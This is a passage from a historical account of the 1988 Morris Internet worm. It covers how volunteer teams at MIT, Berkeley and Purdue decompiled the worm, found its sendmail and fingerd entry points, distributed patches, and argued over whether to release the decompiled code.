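At 2:20 the MIT team called Keith Bostic at Berkeley and arranged to swap code through an MIT machine. The swap didn't happen then because Bostic couldn't get his colleagues to stop and put their work together. The routine that looks for other copies of the worm puzzled the Berkeley group, so Eichin started on it at 2:45 and finished at 3:28. The two teams exchanged code at 5:45.

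### How finished it was on Friday morning

The chronology from the National Computer Security Center's review meeting lists MIT as finishing at 5 a.m. on Friday and Berkeley at 9 a.m., but both times are somewhat early. Eichin and Rochlis describe their team working on routines throughout the morning. Seeley says that by 9 the Berkeley group had disassembled almost all of the worm and decompiled most of it, and then went to get a couple of hours' sleep. At 3:36 p.m. Ts'o announced that the two teams had completely disassembled the program, which is a step short of decompiling it.

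Work continued for another week. DARPA's staff date a preliminary version of the source code to Saturday, and people at three terminals in Berkeley were still decompiling on Monday. Berkeley installed a full version with comments at 3:38 a.m. on Friday 11 November. It came to more than 3,200 lines of C, and Seeley still described it as "mostly complete" the following February.

By Friday morning the teams could explain what the worm did to a machine but not yet why it had spread so fast, even though Eichin had already translated the routine with the faulty check. The routine failed when several copies ran at once or the machine was slow, which is hard to see from reading the instructions for one copy.

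A few questions remained after the teams decompiled the worm. Seeley wanted to simulate the worm's population control because he could not tell what Morris had meant it to achieve. Eichin and Rochlis could not explain why the worm deleted a file called .dumb that it had never created. Seeley thought the deletion was left over from an earlier version.

### Checking the translation

The teams worked fast and made mistakes. At 3:17 a.m. Ts'o and Hal Birkeland of the Media Lab wrongly decided that the worm's password-encryption routine was the one in the standard Unix library, an error Eichin and Rochlis acknowledge. The worm used a different version, which Seeley found was more than nine times faster than the standard one on Utah's VAX 8600.

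Compiling the new source code and comparing the result with the original binary can catch such mistakes. If the two match, the translation hasn't omitted or added anything, although the reader may still misunderstand it. Comparing translations by people who worked separately can also catch mistakes, since they are unlikely to make all the same ones.

In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) studied two independent versions of the worm's code in C and one in VAX assembly language. They agreed in all but the most minor details, and one of the C versions compiled to a binary that matched the worm's except for insignificant differences. This is strong evidence that by the end of November people knew exactly what instructions the worm contained.

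The published analyses also agree on some obscure points. Seeley and the MIT pair both concluded that the worm's routine for guessing addresses on the local network probably never worked. Seeley allowed that his group might have misunderstood the code, but the MIT team had also watched the worm run, and it never attacked an address it had guessed.

### Running the worm on a test network

The MIT team watched the worm on what they called the "virus net", which they had ready by 1 a.m. on Friday. It had two workstations, one to infect and one to record network traffic, and an IBM PC that also monitored traffic. They planned to put the names of other machines in various files on the first workstation and see which of those machines the worm attacked.

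A bridge separated the test machines from the rest of the network and reduced irrelevant traffic. The team considered cutting the connection completely, but their workstations depended on other machines for files and name lookups, and building a network that could run alone would have taken time. They would still have cut the connection if they had thought the risk of infecting other machines was too great.

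At first the MIT team couldn't get the worm to run. It had to be started with a list of files that included the hook's source code, and it quit without a message if the hook was missing. Seeley suspected that Morris did this to slow down people experimenting with the program. The team had to decompile enough of the worm to learn what it needed, and by 3:40 a.m. John Kohl had it running.

The worm soon tried to connect to every gateway it could find, using the mail and finger services and telnet, a remote login service. Later it tried to run commands on one of them. When it attacked another machine in a new way at 4:22, Jon Rochlis said it felt like the movie *Aliens* and asked where Sigourney Weaver was.

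BRL, the Army laboratory, also concentrated on watching the worm. Its staff prepared a version of the operating system that kept special logs, but even with Berkeley's help they could not infect the machine until Saturday. Their problem was probably different from MIT's, since their trap could only catch a copy that arrived over the network. The links between MILNET and the ARPANET were closed for the trap's first several hours, and by then people at many large sites had already removed the worm.

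Watching the worm run on a test network quickly showed which machines it attacked and in what order, but could not rule out a time bomb. If Morris had written the worm to erase disks at Christmas, it could have behaved the same way in November, so somebody had to read the instructions that had not run yet.

### Finding the fingerd flaw again and again

The flaw in fingerd was the last of the worm's entry points that investigators worked out, and they found it without decompiling the worm. At about 6 p.m. on Thursday, Ron Hoffmann of MIT's network staff saw the worm trying to log in to a router from a machine that people had thought was immune because its mail program had debugging turned off. The worm was running there under the user name "nobody", and finger was the only network service that used that name. Hoffmann's group called Berkeley, where people had also concluded that the worm was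 using fingerd.

It was hard to see how the worm attacked fingerd. The program was very short, and it ran only one other program, whose name an outsider could not change. The MIT team confirmed that nobody had tampered with their copy by comparing it with one stored where nobody could alter it. Berkeley could tell them only that the attack involved "shoving some garbage at it".

Bill Sommerfeld, who worked for Apollo Computer and Project Athena, guessed that the garbage the worm sent to fingerd was overwriting the location of the next instruction. He looked at fingerd's source code and found that it read each query with a library routine that never checked the length. To test his guess, he wrote a harmless attack that sent back the word "Bozo!" At least two other groups had worked out the same thing by then or did so within the hour.

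| Time on Thursday | Who explained the flaw | What happened to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | Edward Wang, Berkeley | He mailed it to Mike Karels, who did not see it for about 12 hours |
| 6:00 p.m. | Mike Spitzer and Mike Rowan, Purdue | A mail error kept it from leaving Purdue |
| 6:00 to 7:00 p.m. | Bill Sommerfeld, MIT | MIT told Berkeley by phone, but he mailed nothing out until 12:50 a.m. on Friday |
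| 7:21 p.m. | Liudvikas Bukys, Rochester | He posted it to a Usenet group about Berkeley Unix bugs |
| 7:37 p.m. | Tim Becker, Rochester | His message reached the phage list |

Spafford gives the times for Wang, Purdue and Becker, and Eichin and Rochlis give the time for Bukys. Bukys and Becker may have been reporting the same discovery. Eichin and Rochlis say that Spitzer and Rowan sent their explanation to Spafford and Bostic, but that it went unrecognized "in the heat of the moment". Both this and Spafford's account of the mail error can be true, since a message to Spafford did not have to leave Purdue.

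Wang's message put a correct explanation in a Berkeley mailbox more than 14 hours before Bostic's patch for fingerd, so better analysis would not have shortened the wait. Sommerfeld's explanation got through because MIT telephoned Berkeley, and the patch appeared three or four hours later.

Even earlier, in May 1988, students at the University of California at Santa Cruz apparently broke into a system through a similar overflow in the finger program that users run themselves. The system administrator noticed that fingerd had the same problem, but Seeley says that Berkeley apparently never logged a report of it. If Berkeley had received a report and fixed the flaw, the worm would have had one fewer way in.

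### False leads

On Thursday afternoon, before the MIT team knew about the flaw in fingerd, Milo Medin at NASA told them that the worm seemed to attack network services at random and swamp them with input. The team wondered whether it was exploiting an unknown flaw that all the services shared. That guess was wrong, but such a flaw would have been far worse than a few separate mistakes.

On Thursday evening, Zanarotti and Ts'o found the address of a Berkeley computer called ernie in the binary, next to code that seemed to send ernie a message. They took that routine apart to see what it sent and how often. Nobody at Berkeley could explain why the address was there. Around midnight, the MIT team thought they saw messages going to ernie and replies coming back.

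Tim Shepard, a graduate student, had recorded hundreds of megabytes of traffic on Thursday morning on a part of MIT's network that had infected machines. The computer holding the records was still disconnected, so he had to walk back to his laboratory to look at them. An hour or two later he called to say that there was no unusual traffic to ernie.

The decompiled code showed why ernie, a Berkeley computer, received no messages from the worm. About one time in fifteen, the worm tried to send ernie a single byte, but it opened one type of connection and used a command meant for another, so nothing went out. No program at Berkeley was listening for the message either. Spafford thought Morris might have planned to put a program on ernie to track infections, since even an empty message carries its sender's address, or might have wanted to throw suspicion on Berkeley. Seeley added that the bug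 could have been a trick meant for people who decompiled the worm. A simple mistake seems more likely, given how many others the worm contained.

Partial knowledge also led to a largely ineffective defense. The worm marks a copy that has lost the toss by setting a variable called "pleasequit". Very early on, somebody suggested defining that variable in a machine's system libraries so that every new copy would start out marked to quit. This was easy to do, but whoever proposed it had overlooked how long a losing copy keeps attacking before it stops. Eichin and Rochlis say that it did "almost nothing to stop the virus".

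### Who the volunteers were

Almost everyone on the MIT team belonged to the Student Information Processing Board, a volunteer group that represented students on computing matters, wrote software and helped others with their computers. Eichin and Zanarotti led the decompiling. The other members of the team were Sommerfeld, Ts'o, Rochlis, Kohl, Birkeland and Ken Raeburn. They worked or studied in different parts of the university, so between them they knew most of its networks.

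Berkeley's team included Bostic and Karels from the Computer Systems Research Group, which maintained Berkeley Unix, and Phil Lapsley and Peter Yee from the university's Experimental Computing Facility. It also had unexpected help from people attending the annual Berkeley Unix Workshop, which began at noon Eastern time on Thursday. About 40 prominent system administrators and programmers had come for the workshop, including Seeley from Utah and Chris Torek from the University of Maryland. Their home sites had to fight the worm without them.

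Dave Pare of FX Development arrived at 7:26 p.m., and he and Torek were central to the night's work. According to Fair (2024) in *Anyone ever heard of teaching a case study of Initial Unix?*, a post to a Unix history mailing list, Pare had already written a C decompiler to fix bugs in Empire, a computer game whose author supplied only binaries.

The Purdue group included Spafford, Spitzer, Rowan and Rich Kulawiec, who later offered the unas disassembler to others. Don Becker of Harris Corporation worked separately, and Eichin and Rochlis considered his decompilation the most readable they had seen.

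One advantage these people had over most system managers was Unix source code. According to Eichin and Rochlis, every site that made real progress in understanding the worm had it. Sommerfeld could hardly have checked his guess about fingerd so quickly without it. They also had experience with Unix. Los Alamos, which had no Unix expert on site, could not tell which fixes would work. Finally, the volunteers knew one another, or knew somebody who did, so they could ask for help in the middle of the night.

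Special tools mattered less. Eichin and Rochlis say that their team did most of the work by hand, and they disagreed with the National Computer Security Center, which wanted more sophisticated tools because of its experience with viruses on personal computers. Berkeley had Pare's decompiler and MIT did not, yet both were nearly done on Friday morning. The comparison is imperfect, since the teams shared code and Berkeley was also answering calls from all over the country, but it shows that a good team could manage without a decompiler when the program was small and weakly disguised.

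Eichin and Rochlis also say that academic sites did best and that government and commercial sites lagged. But they were at a university themselves, and two of the best at decompiling the worm, Pare and Becker, worked for companies. The universities' advantage may have been that many of their people could drop everything for two days.

The MIT team also had fewer interruptions. The university's news office held a single press conference at noon on Friday, with about ten camera crews, while the people at Berkeley found it hard to work with reporters constantly pursuing them.

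### What decompiling contributed

Most of the defenses that stopped the worm came before programmers had decompiled it. Bostic posted his first fix and workaround at 5:58 a.m. on Thursday, more than 13 hours before Pare arrived and the Berkeley group began decompiling. His fingerd patch came out at 10:18 that night, almost four hours before Zanarotti's main module compiled. DARPA's staff wrote that many major sites had removed the worm and protected themselves by Thursday evening or early Friday.

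System administrators at Purdue found their workaround by studying captured copies of the worm, without decompiling them. By 4 p.m. on Thursday they had noticed that the worm built its program under the name "sh" in a particular directory. If that directory already contained a directory called "sh", the worm could neither delete it nor write over it. At 9:20 p.m. they confirmed that creating such a directory worked. The reason is visible in the plain-text commands that the worm sent to each new host.

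The decompiled code mainly reassured people. Before it was available, the only way to find out whether the worm had damaged a machine was to inspect that machine. Shepard and Jim Fulton did this for one computer at MIT on Thursday. Shepard reloaded part of its software from tape so that he had programs he could trust, and extended a Unix tool to show when each file had really changed. By 1 p.m. they knew that the worm had not altered any files on that computer. Nobody could have done this for thousands of machines, and inspecting files would not have revealed a time bomb in a worm that was still running.

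Reading the program once showed what it could do on every machine that had run it. Before the press conference, the MIT team told James Bruce, the university's vice president for information systems, that the worm had not destroyed any data or tried to. This was more useful than another patch to a manager deciding whether to erase every disk. The code also showed that the worm had no further ways in, which a day of watching its attacks could not prove. It contained the full list of passwords the worm tried, so administrators could find out which of their users had chosen one.

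The reassurance depended on every copy being the same. Spafford pointed out that an attacker could have released a harmless version to the whole network and a few special ones to chosen targets. Nobody had organized a comparison of copies from different sites, so this would have gone unnoticed. He thought it highly unlikely, given the code and the circumstances, but suggested keeping the possibility in mind for future attacks.

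## The fixes, and how they reached the machines

The main fixes came from Keith Bostic at Berkeley, who posted them in four messages between Thursday morning and Friday afternoon. Each message after the first corrected something in the previous one.

### Four messages from Berkeley

Bostic posted his first message to a Usenet group for Berkeley bug fixes at 5:54 a.m. on Thursday. Four minutes later he mailed the same text to Spafford and another administrator under the heading *Virus (READ THIS IMMEDIATELY)* (1988) and asked them to post it to any suitable newsgroup. This is why Spafford dates the message to 5:54 and Eichin and Rochlis date it to 5:58.

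In the newsgroup version, *V1.67 (Virus posting)* (1988), Bostic told administrators to remove sendmail's debug command, rename the C compiler and the linker, and kill any suspicious processes. (The linker joins compiled code to the system's libraries to make a runnable program.) He thought these steps would immunize a machine. He listed sendmail, broken passwords and remote logins as the worm's ways in, so he did not yet know about fingerd.

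A site with sendmail's source code only had to disable one line and recompile. For everyone else, Bostic explained how to edit the binary. Sendmail compared each command it received with a table of names, which included "debug". He told administrators to find that word in the file and overwrite its first two letters with zeros, so that the worm's request would match nothing. Bostic called this "mildly tricky". The word's position varied between copies of sendmail, and the utility that found it gave the position in decimal on some systems and in octal on others.

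The zeros were a mistake. Programs written in C treat a zero byte as the end of a piece of text, so the patch replaced the command's name, "debug", with an empty one. Eichin and Rochlis explain that an empty command line would then switch on debugging. The patch stopped the worm, which sent the word "debug", but it would have let in an attacker who sent a blank line.

Bostic corrected this at 11:12 a.m. by replacing the zeros with a different value. He also suggested searching the sendmail binary for "debug" as a quick test. If the word was missing, that copy was supposed to be safe. The test worked on a binary as the manufacturer had shipped it, but it gave a false all-clear on one with the 5:54 patch, which had erased the word without closing the hole.

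At 10:18 p.m., in *V1.69 (Virus posting #3)* (1988), Bostic wrote that the previous binary patch "only prevented the current attacker". His new patch replaced "debug" with "showq", the name of the command just before it in sendmail's command table. Sendmail searched the table from the top, so it would stop at the real "showq" and never reach the renamed entry. Administrators had to apply this patch to the original binary. Bostic had advised them, in capitals, to save a copy.

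The 10:18 message also contained a complete new fingerd. It read each query with a routine that stopped at the end of the 512-byte buffer, which closed the hole. Eichin and Rochlis add that the new version ended with an "exit" instead of a "return", so it would never use an overwritten return address. The code in Bostic's posting still returns, but with the length check this makes no difference. Berkeley's license let anyone use the program, so a site that had only binaries could compile and install the new fingerd.

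Bostic's posting arrived damaged at some sites and late at others. The headers on Northwestern University's copy show that it passed through eight other machines and arrived at 12:13 p.m. on Friday, almost 14 hours after he sent it.

Bostic therefore included fingerd again in his last message, *V1.70 (Virus (really worm) posting #4)* (1988), sent at 5:04 p.m. on Friday. Spafford lists a separate reposting of fingerd at 2:20 p.m. and the final message at 5:20. Spafford's two times are exactly three hours apart, so they probably refer to the same message, listed once in Pacific time and once in Eastern.

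By then Bostic believed that the sendmail and fingerd fixes were enough to keep the worm out unless it guessed a password. He recommended leaving the linker renamed for a few more days while administrators checked their machines. As a joke, which the MIT team had agreed to "with glee", he also supplied three corrections to the worm itself, including one for the routine in which Mark Eichin had found the first bug.

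### The directory that blocked the worm

The blocking directory that Purdue's administrators had tested by 9:20 p.m. on Thursday was much simpler to set up. It took a single command, "mkdir /usr/tmp/sh".

Eichin and Rochlis include the same command in their list of defenses and cite a message from Spafford called "A worm 'condom'", so the directory defense in the MIT paper is the Purdue method. They also cite Spafford for the "pleasequit" defense, which he had announced as "A cure!!!!!" but which was largely useless.

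The blocker had to be a directory, as Spafford's listing of the worm's commands shows. The worm first deleted any file called "sh", then checked whether an ordinary file of that name was still there. If so, it gave its program a random name instead. Morris had allowed for a file that the worm could not delete, so a protected file would not have stopped it. But the check ignored directories, so the worm tried to use the blocked name.

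The method's one drawback was that repeated attacks could still slow a machine down, because each attack made it do the work of building the worm twice before failing to save the result.

### Which defenses worked alone

Eichin and Rochlis compared nine defenses by the skill they required, the trouble they caused and how well they worked.

| Defense | What it required | Inconvenience | Did it stop the worm? |
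|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the network | Little skill | Often considerable | Yes, alone |
| Turning off mail | Little skill | For local users and for sites further along | No |
| Removing sendmail's debug command | Little skill, given the posted instructions | None for ordinary users | Only with other fixes |
| Turning off fingerd | Little skill | Annoying to users | Only with other fixes |
| Repairing fingerd | Source code | None | Only with other fixes |
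| Creating the directory /usr/tmp/sh | Little skill | None | Yes, alone |
| Defining "pleasequit" in the system libraries | Little skill | None | Hardly at all |
| Renaming the compiler and linker | Not rated, but only two commands | Some, though much less than leaving the network | Yes, alone |
| Requiring new passwords | Considerable effort | Only for users with weak passwords | Only with other fixes |

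Renaming the compiler and linker worked because, however the worm arrived, the new host had to compile the hook and then link the main program with its own libraries. The worm could do neither if it could not find those tools under their usual names. Bostic gave this advice two hours before his colleague Edward Wang worked out the fingerd attack, but it protected machines against that attack too. Renaming the linker alone was enough, since the compiler needs the linker to produce a program that runs.

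The Purdue directory blocked the worm at almost the same point. But both methods relied on details of Morris's program. A worm that arrived ready to run would not have needed a compiler, and one that used another file name would have avoided the directory. Both methods were good emergency measures, but the flaws in sendmail and fingerd still had to be repaired.

The sendmail patch closed only one route, so the worm was able to get back into Livermore's test VAX. The laboratory's account does not give the route it took. The fingerd attack is likely because it worked on VAXes, but a guessed password or a trusted login would also have been enough. The staff had presumably not renamed the compiler on that machine, since that would have stopped the worm from rebuilding itself there.

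DARPA's staff made a similar mistake in a memorandum now in the Department of Defense file, which describes Bostic's first message as a repair for sendmail and adds that such fixes "generally prevented infection" of clean sites. That was true of everything in the message taken together, but Livermore had shown five days earlier that the sendmail repair alone did not generally prevent infection.

None of the nine defenses specifically blocked logins from trusted machines. A site could still catch the worm from one of those machines after repairing both programs and replacing every weak password. According to DARPA's staff, most local networks dealt with this by switching off the remote command service until their machines were clean.

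Bostic thought administrators could do little about guessed passwords except educate their users, but Livermore made everyone choose a new password and changed the password program to reject the words on several lists, including those the worm had tried. Once the teams had analyzed the worm, someone also posted a tool that repeated its guesses, so that administrators could find weak passwords on their own systems.

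### Los Alamos and Livermore

Bostic sent his fixes to the TCP-IP mailing list, to Usenet and, Seeley reports, directly to important administrators around the country. Ted Ts'o forwarded the first message to colleagues at MIT at 10:07 a.m., assuring them that it was not April 1st. The *Sun-Spots Digest* (1988) carried the same message together with Peter Yee's warning. This relaying was slow and uneven because so many mail systems were switched off.

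The fixes were slow to reach Los Alamos. The chronology from the National Computer Security Center's meeting lists remedies arriving there at 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time, but according to the laboratory's own account, it did not get a copy of the first patch until Thursday evening, about 12 hours after Bostic posted it. The 3 p.m. remedy may have been some other advice.

The researchers at Los Alamos also received conflicting information about the fixes. With no Unix expert, they had trouble judging whether a fix was reliable and finding out who had written it. They seldom received follow-up information.

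Much of the conflict in the advice was real. By Thursday evening, somebody collecting it could have found Bostic's patch with zeros, his correction with a different value, Spafford's "cure", and Spafford's warning that patching sendmail was not enough. A Unix programmer would have seen that Bostic's second patch replaced the first, but anyone else would have seen two nearly identical patches with one number changed and not known which was right. Bostic was right to publish early and correct himself, but his corrections only helped people who received and understood them.

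Livermore, which was in contact with Berkeley by telephone, finished installing its fixes at about the time the first advice reached Los Alamos. It also reached its employees without the network, by handing out a memo at the laboratory's three entrance gates as people came to work and explaining the fixes at a meeting of 300 people.

DARPA's staff thought the sendmail fixes were simple enough to dictate over the telephone. Renaming two programs clearly was, but editing a binary was riskier, because the caller had to work out the right position for each machine and a mistake could damage the program that delivered the mail. The Purdue directory would have been ideal to dictate, but Purdue did not confirm that it worked until Thursday night.

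### Trusting a caller or a patch

In 1988 nobody had a good way to answer Los Alamos's question about who had written a patch. Eichin and Rochlis ask how anyone could know at night that it was really MIT on the telephone, or that Bostic had sent the sendmail patch and not "his evil twin, Skippy". The MIT team had faced the first problem when they called Berkeley early on Friday. They sensibly offered a listed number, but it could confirm who they were only if the other person called back.

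Electronic mail was no better, because anybody could send it under a false name, as Andy Sudduth had done with good intentions. An attacker could have sent a "fix" in Bostic's name that opened a new hole, and frightened administrators would have installed it quickly.

An expert could check Bostic's patches by reading them. The source patch disabled a single line, and the first binary patch changed two bytes. The new fingerd was longer, but it was still a short program, and its source code was available. A manager who could not read C could judge the patches only by the sender's name.

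A finished binary was harder to check. Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics workstations, posted a repaired sendmail to a Usenet group in several parts. Rick Spanbauer, a customer at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, asked what would stop a site that relayed the posting from adding a Trojan horse (hostile code hidden in a useful program). He was especially worried because sendmail normally ran with full control of the machine.

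Replying for the company in *virus, fix for 3000 part 05 of 05 (last)*, Millman (1988) admitted that "there is nothing stopping it". He considered such an attack very unlikely, since the attacker would have to know exactly when the message was coming and how many parts it had, and have a virus ready. Someone signing only as "root" (1988), probably Spanbauer, responded that news systems stored articles in batches and sent them on later. This weakens Millman's argument considerably, because an attacker at a relay could have held the posting and taken their time changing it. Nobody seems to have attacked the fixes in November 1988, even though no one had made it difficult to do so.

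Sending a fix in parts also risked leaving people with only some of it. Bates (1988), a user at NASA's Langley Research Center, had only recently got back on the network when he wrote to the same group on 15 November. He had received the fifth message of five and wanted to know what was in the other four. He also objected to removing the debug command, because he knew people who had needed it to get their mail working. He wanted a version of sendmail that instead refused to enter debugging mode for incoming mail.

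In his last message, Bostic announced that complete copies of all his postings were available on two Berkeley machines. Administrators could fetch them directly and avoid the damage and possible tampering at mail and news relays. This was only a partial remedy, because it required a working Internet connection and came a day and a half after the first patch. The Pentagon's assessment team later wanted a central coordination center that could authenticate the source of corrections.

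### Waiting for the manufacturers

Sites without source code were supposed to get fixes from the company that sold them the computer. Sun reportedly published a fix within five days, according to GAO. Users at major sites told GAO that several other manufacturers had still not supplied patches for sendmail and fingerd more than a month after the worm.

The delay affected some users more than others. The current release of Ultrix, Digital Equipment's version of Unix, had debugging turned off and did not include fingerd, so it was not open to either attack. Sun's binary releases had debugging turned on, but its customers could use Bostic's binary patch while they waited, and the worm could not get into a Sun through fingerd.

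Customers of smaller manufacturers had to improvise. On 11 November, Kang (1988) confirmed in *Pyramid's sendmail* that every standard release of Pyramid's version of Unix had the sendmail flaw. He said that the company's support center would supply a correction, and that anyone in a hurry could use Berkeley's binary patch with a small change. A customer replied in the same discussion that the center had promised a tape in a couple of days. Berkeley's patch had not worked on his system, so he opened the binary in a text editor and changed the word "debug".

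Near the end of November, the owner of a Celerity computer reported that he had patched sendmail "after a bit of fussing" but had found no similar way to patch fingerd. Wagner (1988), in *The Internet Virus*, told him to replace the program with the version posted to Usenet. Bostic's new fingerd had been public for almost four weeks by then. The owner could evidently handle the technical work but didn't know that a fix already existed.

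Officials at one major manufacturer explained to GAO why patches took so long:

- The company sold computers with three or four different designs, each with several versions of Unix, so one repair meant about 12 different patches.
- Staff had to test each patch carefully in case it opened a new hole, and the company's reputation depended on the quality of its software.
- The company had trouble keeping track of customers without maintenance contracts. Contractors resold some of its systems, and it might not know who the final customers were.
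- Sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

Testing is the strongest of these reasons. Bostic's first binary patch did open a new hole, even though he was one of the people who knew Berkeley Unix best. But he corrected the error within hours, and in the meantime the patch blocked the attack under way. Careful testing can justify a few days' delay during an emergency, but it is a poor excuse for a month's, particularly when Berkeley had already published the repairs.

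The cost estimate comes to about a thousand dollars a user, if "thousands" and "millions" are roughly right. That might be plausible for preparing, shipping and supporting a dozen versions on tape. Posting a patch on the network cost almost nothing, as Berkeley and Silicon Graphics showed. But it did not reach customers who were not connected, and it gave the rest no proof of where the patch came from.

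The difficulty of finding customers is more convincing, and it affected routine repairs too. Some manufacturers sent out a patch when they learned of a flaw, while others waited for the next full system release, which could take six to nine months. A Defense Department official pointed out that sites without maintenance contracts might never receive the new release. Eichin and Rochlis found it notable that no manufacturers took part in the review meeting on 8 November, although manufacturers would have to supply many of the lasting repairs.

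Sites did not always install a fix when it arrived. Managers told GAO that they sometimes hesitated to install a new release because it might contain errors of its own, and that a release could be expensive without a maintenance contract. Berkeley avoided the manufacturers' delays by giving its customers source code and publishing its repairs to everybody at once, but each published repair also showed intruders where the flaw was. Intruders broke in at Livermore through a file transfer program that Berkeley had publicly repaired in October, while Livermore was still waiting for one manufacturer to fix it.

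## The dispute over releasing the worm's code

By the weekend after the outbreak, the MIT and Berkeley teams had most of the source code of a working worm, and many machines still had the flaws it exploited. The teams had to decide who else could see the code. On Saturday 5 November, people were arguing heatedly about this on the phage list, and several people had privately written to ask the MIT team for a copy.

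The 1984 Bell Laboratories paper co-written by Morris's father had already warned of a fine line between helping administrators and writing a cookbook for intruders. Seeley quoted that warning at the head of his account of the worm and called it ironic, because the younger Morris had used information from the paper to attack systems.

### Why MIT and Berkeley withheld the code

Eichin and Rochlis felt strongly that everybody should be able to learn how the worm worked, but they thought releasing the source code was more dangerous. Writing a new worm from a description would take a lot of knowledge, while somebody with the source code could add a destructive line or two and recompile it. The MIT and Berkeley teams feared that this would produce "a damaging mutated strain" before many sites had repaired the flaws.

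The MIT team decided, without involving the university's administration, to keep the worm's code private until things calmed down and then consider whom to give it to. It found that most other groups had made the same decision. The team ruled out posting the code publicly.

The worm's structure gave them some reason to worry about releasing the code. Its "cracksome" routine chose among four strategies for finding targets and guessing passwords, and Eichin and Rochlis point out that anyone extending the worm would naturally add new ones to that routine. They also thought a written analysis could be more useful to most people than the code, because it could explain the worm's bugs and side effects. Even the people who translated the worm's faulty check for other copies did not see at first why the worm had spread so fast, which supports this view.

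The published descriptions revealed much of how the worm worked. The MIT paper goes through the worm routine by routine and lists all 432 passwords, and Spafford printed the machine instructions that the worm used against fingerd. An attacker who had captured the worm's three files and knew how to start the main program could have added a destructive line to the hook without decompiling anything, because each copy of the worm passed on the hook's source code. Withholding the decompiled code made a modified worm harder to produce, but probably by less than the MIT team's argument suggests.

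### The case for releasing it

Jerry Saltzer, an MIT professor and the technical director of Project Athena, was among those who argued forcefully that the code should eventually become public. Eichin and Rochlis do not give his reasons. They say their team might release the code once sites had time to install the manufacturers' repairs, so their disagreement with Saltzer may have been mostly about timing.

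Spafford made a fuller case in his first report on the worm. He was invited to the 8 November review meeting at the last moment and could not attend, but he had heard that the people there agreed not to give their code to the general public. Their reasons were that it used too many little-known techniques and would provide a framework for another attack. The agreement must have been informal, since none of the 11 recommendations in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) mentions releasing or withholding the code.

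Spafford thought the policy was well-intended but could only delay matters. By 8 December, five weeks after the outbreak, he knew of at least eleven decompiled versions. He was sure that at least ten times as many were finished or in progress, because the binary was on so many machines and plenty of people had the skills and tools to decompile it.

He also thought that many people had good reason to see the code. Administrators and manufacturers wanted to be sure they had closed every hole the worm used, and studying the code might help them develop defenses against later attacks. Some people who held copies denied this. In his later report, Spafford added that limiting access to detailed information would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer experts able to fight one.

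Seeley addressed a slightly different question, whether publishing details of the worm would do further harm. He saw no point in hiding them "from everyone but the bad guys", because the worm had already "published itself" by sending copies to hundreds or thousands of machines. An attacker would have to decompile it, but that had taken his group only a week. Much of the sendmail attack was visible in the log of any machine the worm had entered, and an attacker could work out the rest from sendmail's source code in a few minutes. The worm's fast password routine was no great secret, since at least two faster ones had been available for a year or more.

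His figure of one week is weak evidence of how long an attacker would have needed, because his group had unusual expertise and Dave Pare's decompiler. However, Don Becker's separate version suggests that a skilled programmer did not need all that help.

Spafford's count of eleven versions is evidence that the code could not stay secret for long, but it does not show that withholding it was useless. The people who had decompiled the worm were skilled, and the MIT team was mainly worried about people who were not. The team also wanted a delay because every week gave more sites time to repair their machines. The plan was weak because nobody knew how long the repairs would take. Some manufacturers took more than a month, and by then there were many copies of the code that could leak.

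Nobody is known to have released a modified version of the worm. That could mean withholding the code worked, or that nobody who had it wanted to do harm. The MIT team's decision to withhold the code was reasonable for the first few weeks. The team had a much weaker case for refusing private copies to manufacturers, who had to write the permanent repairs and already had the source code of the programs under attack.

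Spafford followed much the same policy. His first report contains almost no source code because of what he called concerns about the Internet's "immune system". He described the report as an interim measure, detailed enough to explain the worm but not enough to let anyone build a new one without considerable effort.

### The Purdue listing

On the evening of Wednesday 9 November, the day after the review meeting, Rich Kulawiec of Purdue told the phage list that he was making the unas disassembler available, along with the listing it had produced from the worm. Word spread, and the National Computer Security Center telephoned several people at Purdue, including Spafford, to try to get the listing removed. Eventually somebody called the president of the university, and Purdue deleted the file. On Friday the *New York Times* ran a story about it that Eichin and Rochlis considered heavily slanted.

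Spafford explained both sides to a reporter that day, in the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of ‘Virus’ Program*. The Center and Purdue both worried that anyone who got a significant part of the source code could make something more dangerous. But people whose machines had been infected wanted to see the code to confirm that it had done no damage and that they had closed all the holes. Purdue did not think the file was harmful, but had removed it "in an attempt to be cooperative". Spafford thought that trying to control the information was "a losing battle" because hundreds of copies of the worm were already in circulation.

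Eichin and Rochlis thought the Center should have worried about the decompiled source code, which somebody could compile and run, rather than the disassembled listing. Any infected site could easily produce the same listing by running a disassembler on its own copy of the worm. When the MIT team found out what Purdue had made public, they "wondered what the big deal was". They also objected to the Center pushing people at Purdue around.

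The file may have contained more than Eichin and Rochlis describe. Spafford told the Los Angeles Times that it held copies of the worm and versions that were "somewhat disassembled, somewhat reverse-compiled". Eichin and Rochlis's objection applies fully to the copies and the disassembled listing, which any infected site had or could make, and less well to partly decompiled code, which took skilled people time to produce. But Spafford said that nobody could have built a new version from the material as it stood, so removing it can have done little to prevent another attack.

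The National Computer Security Center was not trying to suppress everything about the worm. Its record of the review meeting, dated 14 November, three days after the story about Purdue, included a draft by Mark Eichin that described the worm routine by routine. The record also recommended developing a common set of tools for analyzing viruses. Kulawiec had offered other programmers a tool of this kind the day after the meeting.

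The Center probably could not have ordered Purdue to remove anything. According to its own record, federal law made the National Institute of Standards and Technology responsible for unclassified systems and the National Security Agency, the Center's parent, responsible for classified ones. The *Los Angeles Times* described the Center's approach to Purdue as a request. But a request from an intelligence agency is hard for a university president to ignore, and this one settled the matter without public discussion of the file's contents.

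### Reports of a second outbreak

On Friday 4 November, before the argument about releasing the code began, Jean Diaz of MIT's Student Information Processing Board forwarded Becker's early, partial decompilation of the worm to the phage list. The message sat in a mail queue at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories for several days, so it appeared after most of the teams had decided to keep their code private. Eichin and Rochlis thought the code posed little danger because it was so incomplete that making it work would have been about as hard as writing a worm from scratch.

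Reporters heard rumors about Diaz's message and the Purdue file and concluded that a second outbreak had brought down the network. On Thursday 10 November one of them called Robert French, another member of the MIT student group, who told him that this had not happened. Eichin and Rochlis believed the story came from a false inference that somebody must have used the code because it was available.

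Two days earlier, people at the review meeting had worried about this sort of mistake and recommended a single government contact for the press, because reporters talking to many sites could repeat one another's errors. Such a contact might have stopped the rumor sooner. But the Center's telephone calls and the resulting newspaper story probably drew more attention to the Purdue file than Kulawiec's message, which went only to a mailing list of a few hundred people.

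### The file-transfer break-ins

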